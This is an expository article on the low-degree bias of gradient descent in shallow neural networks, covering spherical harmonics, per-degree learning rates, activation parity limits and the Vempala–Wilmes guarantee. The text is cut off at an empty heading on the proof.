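# The low-degree bias of gradient descent on shallow neural networks and its match to statistical-query lower bounds

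## The target, the network and the degree of a function

Low-degree bias is the tendency of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, to fit the simple, low-degree parts of a target function long before the complicated, high-degree ones. Any reasonable function of many inputs can be split into a constant (degree 0), a linear part (degree 1), a quadratic part (degree 2) and so on. In *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vempala and Wilmes (2019) proved that networks with a single hidden layer learn the lower-degree parts faster, and worked out how much computation the higher-degree parts require.

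### The learning problem

An input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), whose squares add up to 1, so it is a point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Inputs are drawn uniformly, meaning that patches of the surface with equal area are equally likely. Real data, such as photographs, is not distributed this way, but theorists assume it because the sphere's symmetry lets them calculate almost everything exactly. For instance, the average of x₁ is 0, since x₁ and −x₁ are equally likely, and the average of x₁² is 1/n, since the n squares add up to 1 and all have the same average. With n = 100, a typical coordinate is about 0.1 in size.

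An unknown function g, the target, gives every input a label g(x). The learner gets a supply of inputs with their labels and has to produce a function f that is close to g. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ b_u φ(u·x),

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. Each neuron has a weight vector u, which is also a list of n numbers, and u·x = u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ is large when x points in roughly the same direction as u. The activation function φ is a fixed function of one number that the neuron applies to u·x; without a bend in φ the whole sum would collapse into a linear function of x. Two common choices are the ReLU, max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers by zero, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The output weight b_u sets how much the neuron contributes to the total.

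The network's error is the mean squared error, the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the sphere. The gradient of this error has one slope for each weight, which is how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes these slopes and moves every weight a small step against its slope.

Vempala and Wilmes analysed a simplified version of this procedure. The hidden weight vectors u are random points on the sphere, the output weights b_u start at zero, and training changes only the output weights. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a single sample of inputs, which it reuses at every step. This fixed-feature training is more restrictive than usual practice, where people train all the weights, but it makes learning easier to analyse through the residual g − f. The network outputs zero at the start, so the residual is initially the whole target, and the parts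 of it that shrink during training are the parts the network has learned.

### Splitting a function by degree

We call two functions uncorrelated if the average of their product over the sphere is zero. The usual definition of correlation subtracts the means first, which is unnecessary here because the constant part of a function counts as a separate component. The degree-k component of g, written g_k, is the part of g that is a polynomial of degree k uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The function is the sum of its components, g = g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + ….

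Some functions have only one component. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is purely degree 3 because it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 2 or less. If x₁x₂x₃ is multiplied by any product of at most two coordinates, at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ has an odd power in the result. Flipping the sign of that coordinate flips the sign of the result but leaves the sphere unchanged, so the average over the sphere is zero. The same argument shows that x₁ is purely degree 1 and x₁x₂ is purely degree 2.

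Powers of one coordinate are less tidy. The function x₁² is never negative, so it has a positive average, 1/n, and is therefore correlated with the constant function. It splits as

x₁² = 1/n + (x₁² − 1/n),

a degree-0 component plus a degree-2 component. With x₁³ the overlap is with x₁. The average of x₁³ · x₁ is the average of x₁⁴, which on the sphere is 3/(n(n+2)); dividing by the average of x₁² gives the amount of x₁ to take out:

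x₁³ = 3x₁/(n+2) + (x₁³ − 3x₁/(n+2)).

The first piece has degree 1 and the second degree 3. Although the degree-1 piece has n+2 in its denominator, it accounts for about 61 percent of the average square of x₁³ when n = 100. A network that has fitted only this linear piece has therefore already captured most of x₁³, even though the formula looks cubic.

Components of different degree are uncorrelated by construction. If j < k, then g_j is a polynomial of degree less than k, and g_k is uncorrelated with all such polynomials. The textbook *Spherical Harmonics in p Dimensions* (2012) proves the same fact differently. It starts with the harmonic polynomials, whose second derivatives in the n coordinates add up to zero, and takes those whose terms all have the same degree. Restricted to the sphere, these are the spherical harmonics, and they make up exactly the components defined above. For two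 spherical harmonics of degrees j and k, the divergence theorem shows that (k − j) times the average of their product is zero, so the average is zero whenever j ≠ k.

This matters because of what it does to the error. Write the residual as a sum of its components, square it, and take the average. Every cross term between two different degrees drops out, which leaves

average of (g − f)² = Σₖ average of (g_k − f_k)².

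The formula is Pythagoras' theorem with one axis for each degree. For example, if g = x₁ + 10x₁x₂ and n = 100, the linear term contributes 0.01 to the error of a network that outputs zero, and the quadratic term contributes 0.0098. Once the network has fitted only the linear term, the error is 0.0098, and changing the linear part further cannot lower it. The formula also shows that the polynomial of degree at most k closest to g is g₀ + g₁ + … + g_k, and that the remaining error is the total size of the components above degree k.

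For each unit vector u, there is, up to a constant factor, only one degree-k harmonic that is unchanged by every rotation of the sphere that fixes u. It is a polynomial in u·x, and when scaled to equal 1 at x = u, it is the Gegenbauer polynomial P_k(u·x). For example, P_2(t) = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1), so when u points along the first axis, P_2(u·x) is a rescaling of the degree-2 part of x₁². A hidden neuron φ(u·x) is also unchanged by these rotations, so its degree-k component is a multiple of P_k(u·x).

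### How many functions of each degree there are

The number of independent spherical harmonics of degree k in n dimensions is

N(n,k) = C(n+k−1, k) − C(n+k−3, k−2),

where C(a,b) counts the ways to choose b things out of a, and the second term is zero when k is 1. The form comes from *Ball Prolate Spheroidal Wave Functions In Arbitrary Dimensions* (2018), and the reason for it is short. The first term counts the products of k coordinates, repeats allowed. But some combinations of them contain the factor x₁² + … + xₙ², which equals 1 on the sphere, so they are really polynomials of degree k − 2. The second term takes those away.

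| Degree k | An example | N(100,k) | 100^k/k! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 5,049 | 5,000 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 171,600 | 166,667 |
| 4 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4,416,225 | 4,166,667 |

The last column is the usual approximation, n^k/k!, which improves as n grows. Each extra degree multiplies the count by roughly n/k, and this growth explains nearly every resource requirement in the theory. With n = 100, a learner that knows only that the target has degree 4 must determine more than four million coefficients. The count also sets the size of the Gegenbauer polynomials, because the average square of P_k(u·x) is exactly 1/N(n,k) (*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, 2019). For n = 100 and k = 4, the typical size of P_k(u·x) is therefore about 0.0005, although it equals 1 at x = u.

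For other kinds of input, the corresponding basis consists of products of distinct coordinates when each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random (the Boolean cube), and of Hermite polynomials, such as x₁² − 1 and x₁³ − 3x₁, when the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Yang and Salman (2019) proved in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that the quantities determining how readily a very wide network learns each degree become the same in all three cases as n grows, so results transfer fairly easily from one case to another.

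Yang and Salman also give an example where the count is impractically large. For images of 576 pixels, the functions of degree up to 5 span a space of dimension about 5 × 10¹¹, while ImageNet, one of the largest public image collections, had about 15 million images.

### What the bias is, and three things it is not

Low-degree bias is a claim about the order in which the components of the residual shrink and how fast they do so. Vempala and Wilmes compare the proportion of each component that a training step removes, because a large component can lose more in absolute terms just by being large. Suppose the residual has size 1 in degree 1 and size 10 in degree 3, and one step removes 0.1 of the first and 0.01 of the second. The step has removed 10 percent of the degree-1 part and 0.1 percent of the degree-3 part, so the rate of progress in degree 1 relative to degree 3 is 100. The bias is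 the claim that this ratio is above 1 whenever the first degree is the lower one, and far above 1 when n is large, at least among the degrees that the activation function can reach. If the ratio is large enough, the network learns the components in order of degree, and stopping training early gives a network close to g₀ + g₁ + … + g_k for some small k, with almost none of the rest of the target learned.

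The size of the gap depends on the network. Yang and Salman studied the functions that random networks compute before training and found a strong bias towards low degree with ReLU. With sigmoid-like activations, larger weights and greater depth could make the bias arbitrarily weak but never reverse it.

The bias favors functions of low degree, even when they take many parameters to write down. It puts a general linear function of 100 inputs, which has degree 1 and needs 100 coefficients, ahead of the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, which has degree 10 and only one term. The number of terms also depends on the choice of axes, since (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n becomes a single coordinate after a rotation, while no rotation changes a function's degree. Whether gradient descent can exploit a small number of terms is a separate question, which Andoni, Panigrahy and colleagues (2014) posed as an open problem in *Learning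 Polynomials with Neural Networks*. In their experiments, networks with only 5n hidden units reduced the training error on quadratics and cubics with n terms, for n up to 80, which is encouraging, but they had no proof.

Frequency is more closely related to degree. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that a deep ReLU network fits the slow waves in a sum of sine waves before the fast ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) states spectral bias more generally, for any suitable family of basis functions ordered from low to high. On the sphere, the natural ordering is by degree, which does not measure how fast a function oscillates along one coordinate. As a formula, x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ is linear in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so it does not oscillate in that sense, but its degree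 is 10. Conversely, sin(10x₁) goes through about three full waves between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. But when n is 10,000, nearly every input on the sphere has x₁ between −0.04 and 0.04, where the curve is almost straight, so the function is very nearly of degree 1 there.

The confusion that does most harm, I think most theorists would agree, is with good generalisation.

A bias toward low-degree functions can lead a network to a wrong answer. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The inputs are strings of +1 and −1, the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and the training data contains only strings with x₁ = 1. On that data the target equals x₂ + x₃x₄, which has lower degree, so a learner with the bias settles on that function. On the unseen strings, where x₁ = −1, the target equals −(x₂ + x₃x₄), so the learner gets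 the sign wrong whenever the target is not zero.

Abbe and colleagues describe which function a network reaches at the end of training, among those that fit the data equally well, not how fast it learns each degree. They proved the low-degree bias for random-features models and two kinds of linear network, and saw it in experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind language models. The bias is also less robust than the example suggests. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that several effects weaken it when the inputs are not Boolean. Image classifiers complicate the picture further. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs found that changes which raise accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, tend to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the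 examples of each class.

### From 2014 to 2019

Andoni and colleagues gave one of the early guarantees for gradient descent on networks of this shape. Their target is a polynomial of degree k, their activation is the exponential function, and their inputs and weights are complex numbers for convenience. They proved that when only the output weights are trained, on the order of n^(2k)/ε² random hidden neurons are enough to reach error ε. They also proved that gradient descent succeeds when it trains both layers, with about n^(6k)/ε³ neurons. With that many neurons, the output weights reach a good setting before any hidden neuron has moved far, so the hidden layer stays nearly fixed. Both network sizes are impractical. For n = 100 and k = 2, n^(2k) is 10⁸ and n^(6k) is 10²⁴.

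In 2018, Rahaman and colleagues published experiments on the order of learning, which they saw as a possible reason why networks with far more weights than data still generalise. The paper by Vempala and Wilmes, which first appeared the same year and was published by the Conference on Learning Theory in 2019, joins the two lines of work. Vempala and Wilmes read "low frequency" as "low degree" and derived the order of learning from the mathematics of the sphere. They also dropped the assumption that the target is a polynomial, and allowed sigmoids and ReLUs. In their setting, n^O(k) neurons, samples and steps bring the network close to the best degree-k approximation of the target. Any statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that learns only from approximate averages over the data, needs n^Ω(k) queries. In both bounds, the exponent is some constant times k.

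Recent papers still use this setting. *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (2025) uses polynomials on the sphere as its test problem, and *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) bases a theory of deep networks on the same split by degree.

The 2019 result raises two questions. The first is why gradient descent, which has no built-in notion of degree, should learn a target's components in this order. The second is whether the n^k growth in required resources is inherent to the problem, or arises only for networks with a frozen hidden layer and for algorithms that make limited use of the labels.

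## Why gradient descent learns low-degree parts first

The order of learning comes from the sphere, although nothing in gradient descent refers to the degree of a function. Each entry of the gradient is an average over the sphere, which is rotationally symmetric. For fixed-feature training, this is enough to calculate how fast each component of the target disappears from the residual.

### One training step

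Let H = g − f be the residual. The output weight b_u affects the network only through the term b_u φ(u·x), so the slope of the error with respect to b_u is

−2 × the average over x of φ(u·x) H(x).

A gradient descent step raises b_u if neuron u's output correlates positively with the residual and lowers it if the correlation is negative. If the correlation is close to zero, b_u barely changes.

This average depends on u, which is a point on the same sphere as the inputs. Vempala and Wilmes therefore treat it as an operator J, a rule that turns one function on the sphere into another:

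(JH)(u) = the average over x of φ(u·x) H(x).

With their learning rate of 1/(2m), a step adds (JH)(u)/m to each b_u. The network's output at x then changes by the average of (JH)(u) φ(u·x) over the m hidden neurons. When m is large, this is close to the average over all directions u, which is J again, now applied to JH. So one step replaces the residual H by

H − J(JH).

With finitely many neurons and samples, both averages have some error, which Vempala and Wilmes control by taking enough of each. The calculations below use exact averages.

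The value of J(JH) at x is also the average over x′ of K(x, x′) H(x′), where K(x, x′) is the average over u of φ(u·x) φ(u·x′). Much of the literature starts from K, called a kernel, and studies training as a process that K governs.

### One multiplier for each degree

Take the activation φ(t) = t³ and the residual H = x₁x₂x₃. Expanding (u·x)³ and multiplying by x₁x₂x₃ gives a long sum, but flipping the sign of one coordinate shows that nearly every term averages to zero. Only 6u₁u₂u₃ · x₁²x₂²x₃² survives, so

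(JH)(u) = 6u₁u₂u₃ / (n(n+2)(n+4)).

Applying J gives the original function, written in u and multiplied by a small number. For H = x₁, the same activation gives 3u₁/(n(n+2)), which is again the original function, multiplied by a different number.

This happens for every activation. By the Funk–Hecke theorem, JP = α_k P for every spherical harmonic P of degree k, where

α_k = the average over x of φ(u·x) P_k(u·x),

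and P_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial. The multiplier α_k depends on the activation, the dimension and the degree, but not on which harmonic of that degree J acts on.

This follows from rotational symmetry. The number u·x depends only on the angle between u and x, and a rotated input is as likely as the original, so rotating the residual rotates JH by the same amount. J also preserves degree. Only the degree-k component of φ(u·x) correlates with a degree-k harmonic. That component is a multiple of P_k(u·x), which is a degree-k harmonic in u as well as in x, and averaging such functions over x gives another degree-k harmonic in u.

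The harmonic P_k(v·x) is symmetric about the direction v. Applying J to it gives a harmonic of degree k that is also unchanged by rotations that fix v. Only one such harmonic exists up to a constant factor (*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, 2023), so the result is a constant times P_k(v·u). Setting u = v, where P_k equals 1, shows that the constant is α_k, and rotating v shows that it is the same for every direction.

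Every degree-k harmonic is a weighted sum of these special harmonics P_k(v·x) with different directions v. Such sums form a linear space that rotations map into itself, and the only nonzero space of degree-k harmonics with that property is the full space. The full space is therefore called irreducible under rotations. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using spherical harmonics whenever a learning problem has rotational symmetry.

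The consequence for training is short. A step multiplies the degree-k part of the residual by

1 − α_k²,

and after t steps the factor is (1 − α_k²)^t, or about e^(−α_k² t) when α_k is small. The square appears because the residual passes through the hidden layer twice, once when it determines the gradient and once when the changed weights produce a new output.

A network with a frozen hidden layer learns the target function's components of different degrees independently, starting on all of them from the first step. It learns the lower-degree components much faster, so they finish first.

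### Why the multiplier falls with the degree

The next step uses N(n,k), the number of independent degree-k harmonics. Let s_k² be the average square of the degree-k component of φ(u·x). It measures how strong the activation is in degree k and, by symmetry, is the same for every neuron.

Choose N(n,k) uncorrelated degree-k harmonics Y₁, Y₂, …, each with average square 1. They act as perpendicular axes for the degree-k functions, so the squared correlations of one neuron with all of them add up to s_k², by Pythagoras' theorem. The correlation of neuron u with Y_j is (JY_j)(u), which equals α_k Y_j(u), and the average of its square over all u is α_k². Adding this up over the N(n,k) axes gives N(n,k) · α_k² = s_k², or

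α_k² = s_k² / N(n,k).

A random neuron spreads its degree-k strength over N(n,k) axes, so its squared overlap with any one of them averages 1/N(n,k) of the total. Since N(n,k) is about n^k/k!, learning slows by a factor of roughly n/k when the degree rises from k−1 to k, even if the activation is equally strong in both degrees.

*Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2022) likewise writes the eigenvalues of any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs as a strength divided by N(n,k). *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) describes the resulting pattern in high dimension as blocks of equal eigenvalues, one for each degree, with wide gaps between the blocks. The counting argument also applies to later layers. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*,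 if a layer's input has M degrees of freedom, a random weight vector has a squared overlap of only about M^(−k) with a given degree-k component.

### Learning times with 100 inputs

The strengths s_k² depend on the scale of the inputs. In this example, each input has length √n instead of 1, so u·x has a typical size of 1. Suppose n = 100 and the activation has strength 1 in each of degrees 1, 2 and 3, as the function z + (z² − 1)/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/√6 approximately does. The decay rates α_k² are then 1/100, 1/5,049 and 1/171,600. The degree-k part of the residual shrinks as e^(−t/N(n,k)), where t is the number of training steps at the learning rate above.

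| Degree | Decay rate | Left when degree 1 is down to 1% | Time until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/100 | 1% | 461 |
| 2 | 1/5,049 | 91% | 23,250 |
| 3 | 1/171,600 | 99.7% | 790,000 |

At time 461, the network has learned nearly all of the linear part, 9 percent of the quadratic part and 0.3 percent of the cubic part. The cubic part takes more than 1,700 times as long to learn as the linear part.

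Common activations widen these gaps, because their strength usually falls as the degree rises. For the ReLU with inputs of length 10, s_k² is 0.25 in degree 1, about 0.079 in degree 2, zero in degree 3 and about 0.0065 in degree 4. The times until 1 percent is left are about 1,840 for degree 1, 294,000 for degree 2 and 3.1 billion for degree 4.

A larger learning rate does not help much. It speeds up every degree by the same factor, and a component grows instead of shrinking once the learning rate times α_k² is too large. For this ReLU, the constant part of the residual has α₀² of about 0.16, so it starts to grow once the learning rate is about 12.5 times the one used here. Raising the learning rate to that limit would cut the 3.1 billion steps to about 250 million at best.

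Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, turned this picture into a limit theorem. They follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on inputs of length √n. With unlimited data, at any time well between n^j and n^(j+1), the learned function is the best polynomial of degree j or less, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. If the loss is plotted against the logarithm of time, it goes down in a staircase, with one step for each degree. (With a limited sample, the staircase for new inputs stops at a degree that the sample size sets.)

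In finite dimensions, the steps in learning are gradual, and they become sharper as n grows. With equal strengths and n = 100, the network has already learned 18 percent of the degree-2 part at time n^1.5 = 1,000. With n = 10,000, it has learned 2 percent at time n^1.5 = 1,000,000. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same sharpening in their simulations.

### The theorem of Vempala and Wilmes

Vempala and Wilmes state the bias as a relative rate of progress, which is the fraction of the degree-k residual that a step removes divided by the same fraction for degree l. They measure the size of a residual by its root mean square. With exact averages, the relative rate is α_k²/α_l² at every step. For the cubic activation above, α₁/α₃ = (n + 4)/2, so when n = 100 the network learns x₁ at 52² = 2,704 times the speed of x₁x₂x₃, although each neuron computes a cube.

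Their theorem covers networks with sigmoid neurons, inputs of length 1, and any bounded target that is odd, meaning that g(−x) = −g(x). For any two degrees k < l and threshold ε, if the numbers of neurons and samples are both n^O(l) times a polynomial in 1/ε, then with high probability gradient descent makes progress in degree k at least n^Ω(l−k) times as fast as in degree l. This holds at every step where the degree-k and degree-l parts of the residual both have size at least ε.

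The proof compares the real training step with an ideal one that changes the residual by J(JH). Random neurons and samples make the actual change differ slightly from this, and using more of both reduces the difference. The smallest change in the comparison is the one in degree l, which is about α_l² ε. Once the error is well below that, the measured ratio agrees with α_k²/α_l² up to a constant factor. The threshold ε is necessary because sampling error can be larger than the change in a component that is nearly zero.

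The theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, which depends on the scale of the inputs. On a sphere of radius 1, u·x is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 when n = 100. The sigmoid's series begins 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48, so at t = 0.1 the linear term is 0.025 and the cubic term has size about 0.00002. The sigmoid is therefore almost linear at typical inputs, and the neuron's strength in degree 3 is tiny even before the division by N(n,3).

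If a_k is the coefficient of t^k in the power series of a smooth activation, then α_k is close to a_k k!/n^k for large n. From one degree to the next, α_k² falls by a factor of about n² instead of n. A sigmoid has no even degrees above 0, so its relevant steps are two degrees apart, and α_k² falls by a factor of about n⁴ at each step. For a sigmoid at n = 100, progress in degree 1 is about 450 million times as fast as in degree 3.

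Half of that exponent comes from the choice of input scale. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) uses inputs of length √n so that u·x has variance of order 1 and the activation's curvature matters. For the sigmoid at n = 100, this scaling lowers the relative rate from about 450 million to roughly 110,000.

Stretching the inputs further, or equivalently making the hidden weights larger, turns the sigmoid into a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. The step function's relative rate is exactly (n + 1)², or 10,201. This is one way to see why Yang and Salman found a weaker bias with larger weights.

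For the ReLU, by contrast, a change of scale multiplies every α_k by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged, because multiplying the ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by that constant.

### Degrees that an activation cannot reach

Any function of one variable is the sum of an even part, which does not change when t becomes −t, and an odd part, which changes sign. The Gegenbauer polynomial P_k is even when k is even and odd when k is odd, so only the part of φ with the same parity as k contributes to the average that defines α_k. For many activations, one of the two parts is almost trivial.

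The neurons in Vempala and Wilmes's networks have no bias term (a constant added to u·x before the activation). In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) worked out which functions such networks can reach for many activations. The ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, so its odd part, t/2, has only degree 1. The sigmoid is the constant 1/2 plus an odd function.

| Activation | Its parts | Degrees within reach without bias terms |
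|---|---|---|
| ReLU; its smooth relatives softplus and GELU | odd part is t/2 | 1 and all even degrees |
| Sigmoid | even part is the constant 1/2 | 0 and all odd degrees |
| Tanh | even part is zero | all odd degrees |
| ELU and SELU, ReLU variants that curve below zero | neither part is a polynomial | all degrees |

For the ReLU, α₃ = α₅ = … = 0, so a bias-free ReLU network with a frozen hidden layer never learns x₁x₂x₃, no matter how many neurons, samples and steps it uses. The same network with sigmoid activations learns x₁x₂x₃ slowly but never learns x₁x₂. The low-degree bias breaks down for these networks, since the ReLU network eventually learns a degree-4 target but never a degree-3 one.

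Even with trained hidden weights, a bias-free ReLU network cannot represent odd-degree harmonics above degree 1. Since max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t, subtracting the network's output at −x from its output at x gives Σ b_u (u·x), where u are the hidden weight vectors and b_u the output weights. This is linear in x whatever the weights are. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved this limitation in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* by computing the harmonic components of a single neuron, and then trained a network to see its effect.

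On a circle, the degree of a harmonic is its frequency. In one experiment, a bias-free ReLU network with 2,000 hidden neurons was fitted to 51 points from the function cos(3θ) by training only the output weights. The network matched all 51 points using only even frequencies, but was badly wrong between them. It could do this because an even function can take any values on a set of points that contains no two opposite ones. The same procedure worked well on cos(4θ). A small training error is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the odd part of its target.

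Bias terms remove the gap. A neuron with a bias computes φ(u·x + c), which moves the ReLU's corner away from zero, so the odd part of the shifted function is no longer linear. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) explains the same effect by treating the bias as an extra input coordinate with a constant value. In the enlarged space, x₁x₂x₃ multiplied by that coordinate has degree 4, which the ReLU can learn, and on the actual data this product is a constant multiple of x₁x₂x₃.

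Holzmüller and Schölpple found that when the hidden layer stays frozen, random biases fill the gap, whereas biases fixed at zero are equivalent to having none. If training also changes the biases, starting them at zero is enough. A second hidden layer also fills the gap if the activation is neither even nor odd.

### Activations that change the order

An activation can overturn this bias if its higher-degree components are strong enough. Since α_k² = s_k²/N(n,k), a network learns cubic parts faster than linear ones only if s_3² is more than N(n,3)/N(n,1) times s_1². This factor is 1,716 for n = 100 and grows like n².

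Such activations exist, but the plain cube is not one of them on the unit sphere, because t³ contains the linear piece 3t/(n+2), which is enough to make the network learn x₁ much earlier than x₁x₂x₃. Removing that piece leaves a multiple of P₃. A network with P₃ as its activation learns x₁x₂x₃ but never x₁, because all its other multipliers are zero. Adding back a small linear term lets the network learn both, in an order that depends on the size of the term. An activation that is merely stronger than usual in high degrees narrows the gaps without reversing them.

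The low-degree bias arises because N(n,k) grows with k and the activation does not offset that growth. In high dimension, none of the activations in the table above comes close to offsetting it. The multipliers are equal within a degree because inputs are assumed to be uniformly distributed on the sphere. For other input distributions, the eigenfunctions of J are generally not the spherical harmonics.

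### Training both layers close to the starting point

If a network is very wide and its weights are scaled suitably, gradient descent on both layers moves each hidden weight so little that the output is nearly linear in the weight changes. The neural tangent kernel then replaces K. Its value at two inputs is the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at those inputs. This kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs, so each degree still has a single multiplier. The multipliers differ from those of K, but their order usually stays the same.

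The derivative of the network's output with respect to a hidden weight u_i is a constant times x_i φ′(u·x), where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Degree-k terms arise mainly when the coordinate x_i multiplies a degree-(k−1) component of φ′. That component is spread over about n^(k−1) dimensions, and the coordinate adds another factor of n, so the tangent kernel's multiplier for degree k is of order n^(−k), as it is for fixed features. The limit theorem of Ghosh and colleagues covers both the fixed-feature kernel and the tangent kernel.

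In low dimensions, gradient descent does not always learn the lowest degree first. Basri and colleagues calculated the tangent kernel for a bias-free ReLU network on a circle when training changes only the hidden weights. The multipliers are 0.101 for the constant, 0.25 for frequency 1, 0.113 for frequency 2 and 0.015 for frequency 4. Components with larger multipliers are learned faster, so the network learns the constant third, after frequencies 1 and 2. The odd frequencies from 3 up have multiplier zero, and *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves the same for ReLU networks on spheres of any dimension. With bias terms, according to *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020), the tangent kernel has a nonzero multiplier for every degree at any depth.

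These kernels can also be studied with the dimension n fixed as the degree k grows. N(n,k) then grows only polynomially in k, and how fast the multipliers fall depends mostly on the activation's smoothness. For ReLU networks they fall like k^(−n), apart from the gaps. For infinitely smooth activations they fall exponentially, and *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) gives this as the reason such networks learn high frequencies prohibitively slowly in this regime. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) also finds slower decay for ReLU than for tanh.

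On the circle (n = 2), the ReLU rule predicts that the learning time grows like k². Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks with bias terms on 1,001 points and recording how long each took to get within 5 percent of a wave of frequency k. The time grew like k^1.94 for a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, which is far outside the setting of the calculation, and 2.11 for a residual network (one whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it) with ten hidden layers.

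## The guarantee: gradient descent reaches the best degree-k approximation

The learning speeds above come from exact averages over the sphere, as if the network had infinitely many neurons and training samples. Vempala and Wilmes proved that gradient descent behaves nearly the same way with finitely many of each, which gives the n^O(k) guarantee from the opening section.

### The theorem

Training uses the fixed-feature procedure from the opening section, with m hidden neurons and a single sample of m labelled inputs. The neurons are sigmoids without bias terms, the labels are noiseless, and the target g can be any bounded odd function.

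Write ‖g‖ for the root mean square of g, and suppose that the best polynomial of degree at most k lies within a root-mean-square distance ε₀ of g. Then for every ε > 0, with high probability, the trained network has a mean squared error of at most ε₀ + ε, given

- m = n^O(k) · poly(‖g‖/ε) neurons and the same number of samples,
- at most n^O(k) · log(‖g‖/ε) steps.

The same statement holds for ReLU neurons and even targets. The parity conditions are needed because, without bias terms, each activation can reach only certain degrees. It is slightly odd that the bound adds a root mean square (ε₀) to a mean square (ε). The last line of the proof has ε₀² instead of ε₀, which is smaller when ε₀ is below 1.

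A more general version covers any activation with values between −1 and 1. For a finite set S of degrees, let α be the smallest |α_k| over k in S, where α_k is the multiplier that J applies to degree k. Gradient descent gets within ε of the best approximation built from the degrees in S, with a number of neurons and samples polynomial in 1/α and ‖g‖/ε. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/α and logarithmic in ‖g‖/ε. For the sigmoid, α is about n^(−k) when S contains the odd degrees up to k, which gives the statement above.

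Vempala and Wilmes define α through s_k, the size of the degree-k component of a neuron, but their proof uses α as a lower bound on |α_k|, which is smaller by a factor of √N(n,k). The theorem is true only if α is a lower bound on |α_k|. If α were defined through s_k, the theorem would wrongly imply that a fixed number of neurons can learn every quadratic function in any dimension, because a bounded activation can have an s_2 that does not shrink as n grows.

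### What "agnostic" adds

An agnostic guarantee does not assume that the target belongs to the class the learner is compared against. For example, the function that equals 1 when x₁ is positive and −1 when x₁ is negative is odd and bounded, so the theorem applies, even though the function has a jump and is therefore not a polynomial. Its average square is 1, and for large n the best linear function leaves a mean squared error of about 0.36, the best cubic about 0.26, and the best polynomial of degree 5 about 0.21.

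Unlike a theorem about polynomial targets, the agnostic theorem applies here, and it gives a guarantee for every k. If the network size and number of steps grow as some power of n, the error is near 0.36. A larger power brings it to 0.26, and so on. The algorithm does not take k as an input, and k affects only the size of the network and the number of steps.

The guarantee is only as good as the best degree-k approximation to the target, though. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ and k = 3, that approximation is the zero function, so a network that has learned nothing satisfies the theorem.

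### Targets that are themselves networks

Vempala and Wilmes also apply the theorem to a target that is itself a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network without bias terms. Let a be the sum of the absolute values of its output weights, and let b be the largest length of a hidden weight vector. Gradient descent then reaches a mean squared error of at most ε with

m = a · n^O(b log(ab/ε))

neurons and samples, and n^O(b log(ab/ε)) steps.

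The argument approximates each sigmoid by a polynomial. For an input of length 1, u·x lies between −b and b. On that interval, a polynomial of degree O(b log(ab/ε)) stays within ε/a of the sigmoid. Summing these polynomials with the neurons' output weights gives a polynomial within ε of the target, and the main theorem then guarantees that gradient descent does nearly as well as this polynomial. The theorem covers degree 0, so it also handles the sigmoid's constant part.

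The argument requires a bound on the hidden weights because a longer weight vector makes the sigmoid steeper, and a steeper curve needs a polynomial of higher degree to approximate it. If the weight bound b grows with n, so does the exponent. The corollary excludes targets whose weights and biases grow with the dimension, so it avoids earlier hardness results for learning small networks, which used such targets. Halving ε multiplies the corollary's bound by n^O(b).

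The corollary is very pessimistic for moderate weights because it covers the worst input, where |u·x| = b, while a typical |u·x| is only b/√n. With n = 100, a = 10 and b = 2, the target network differs from a constant plus a linear function by at most 0.0063 in root mean square. Degree 1 is enough for most purposes in this case, and higher degrees matter only when b is comparable to √n or the required error is tiny.

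### The proof

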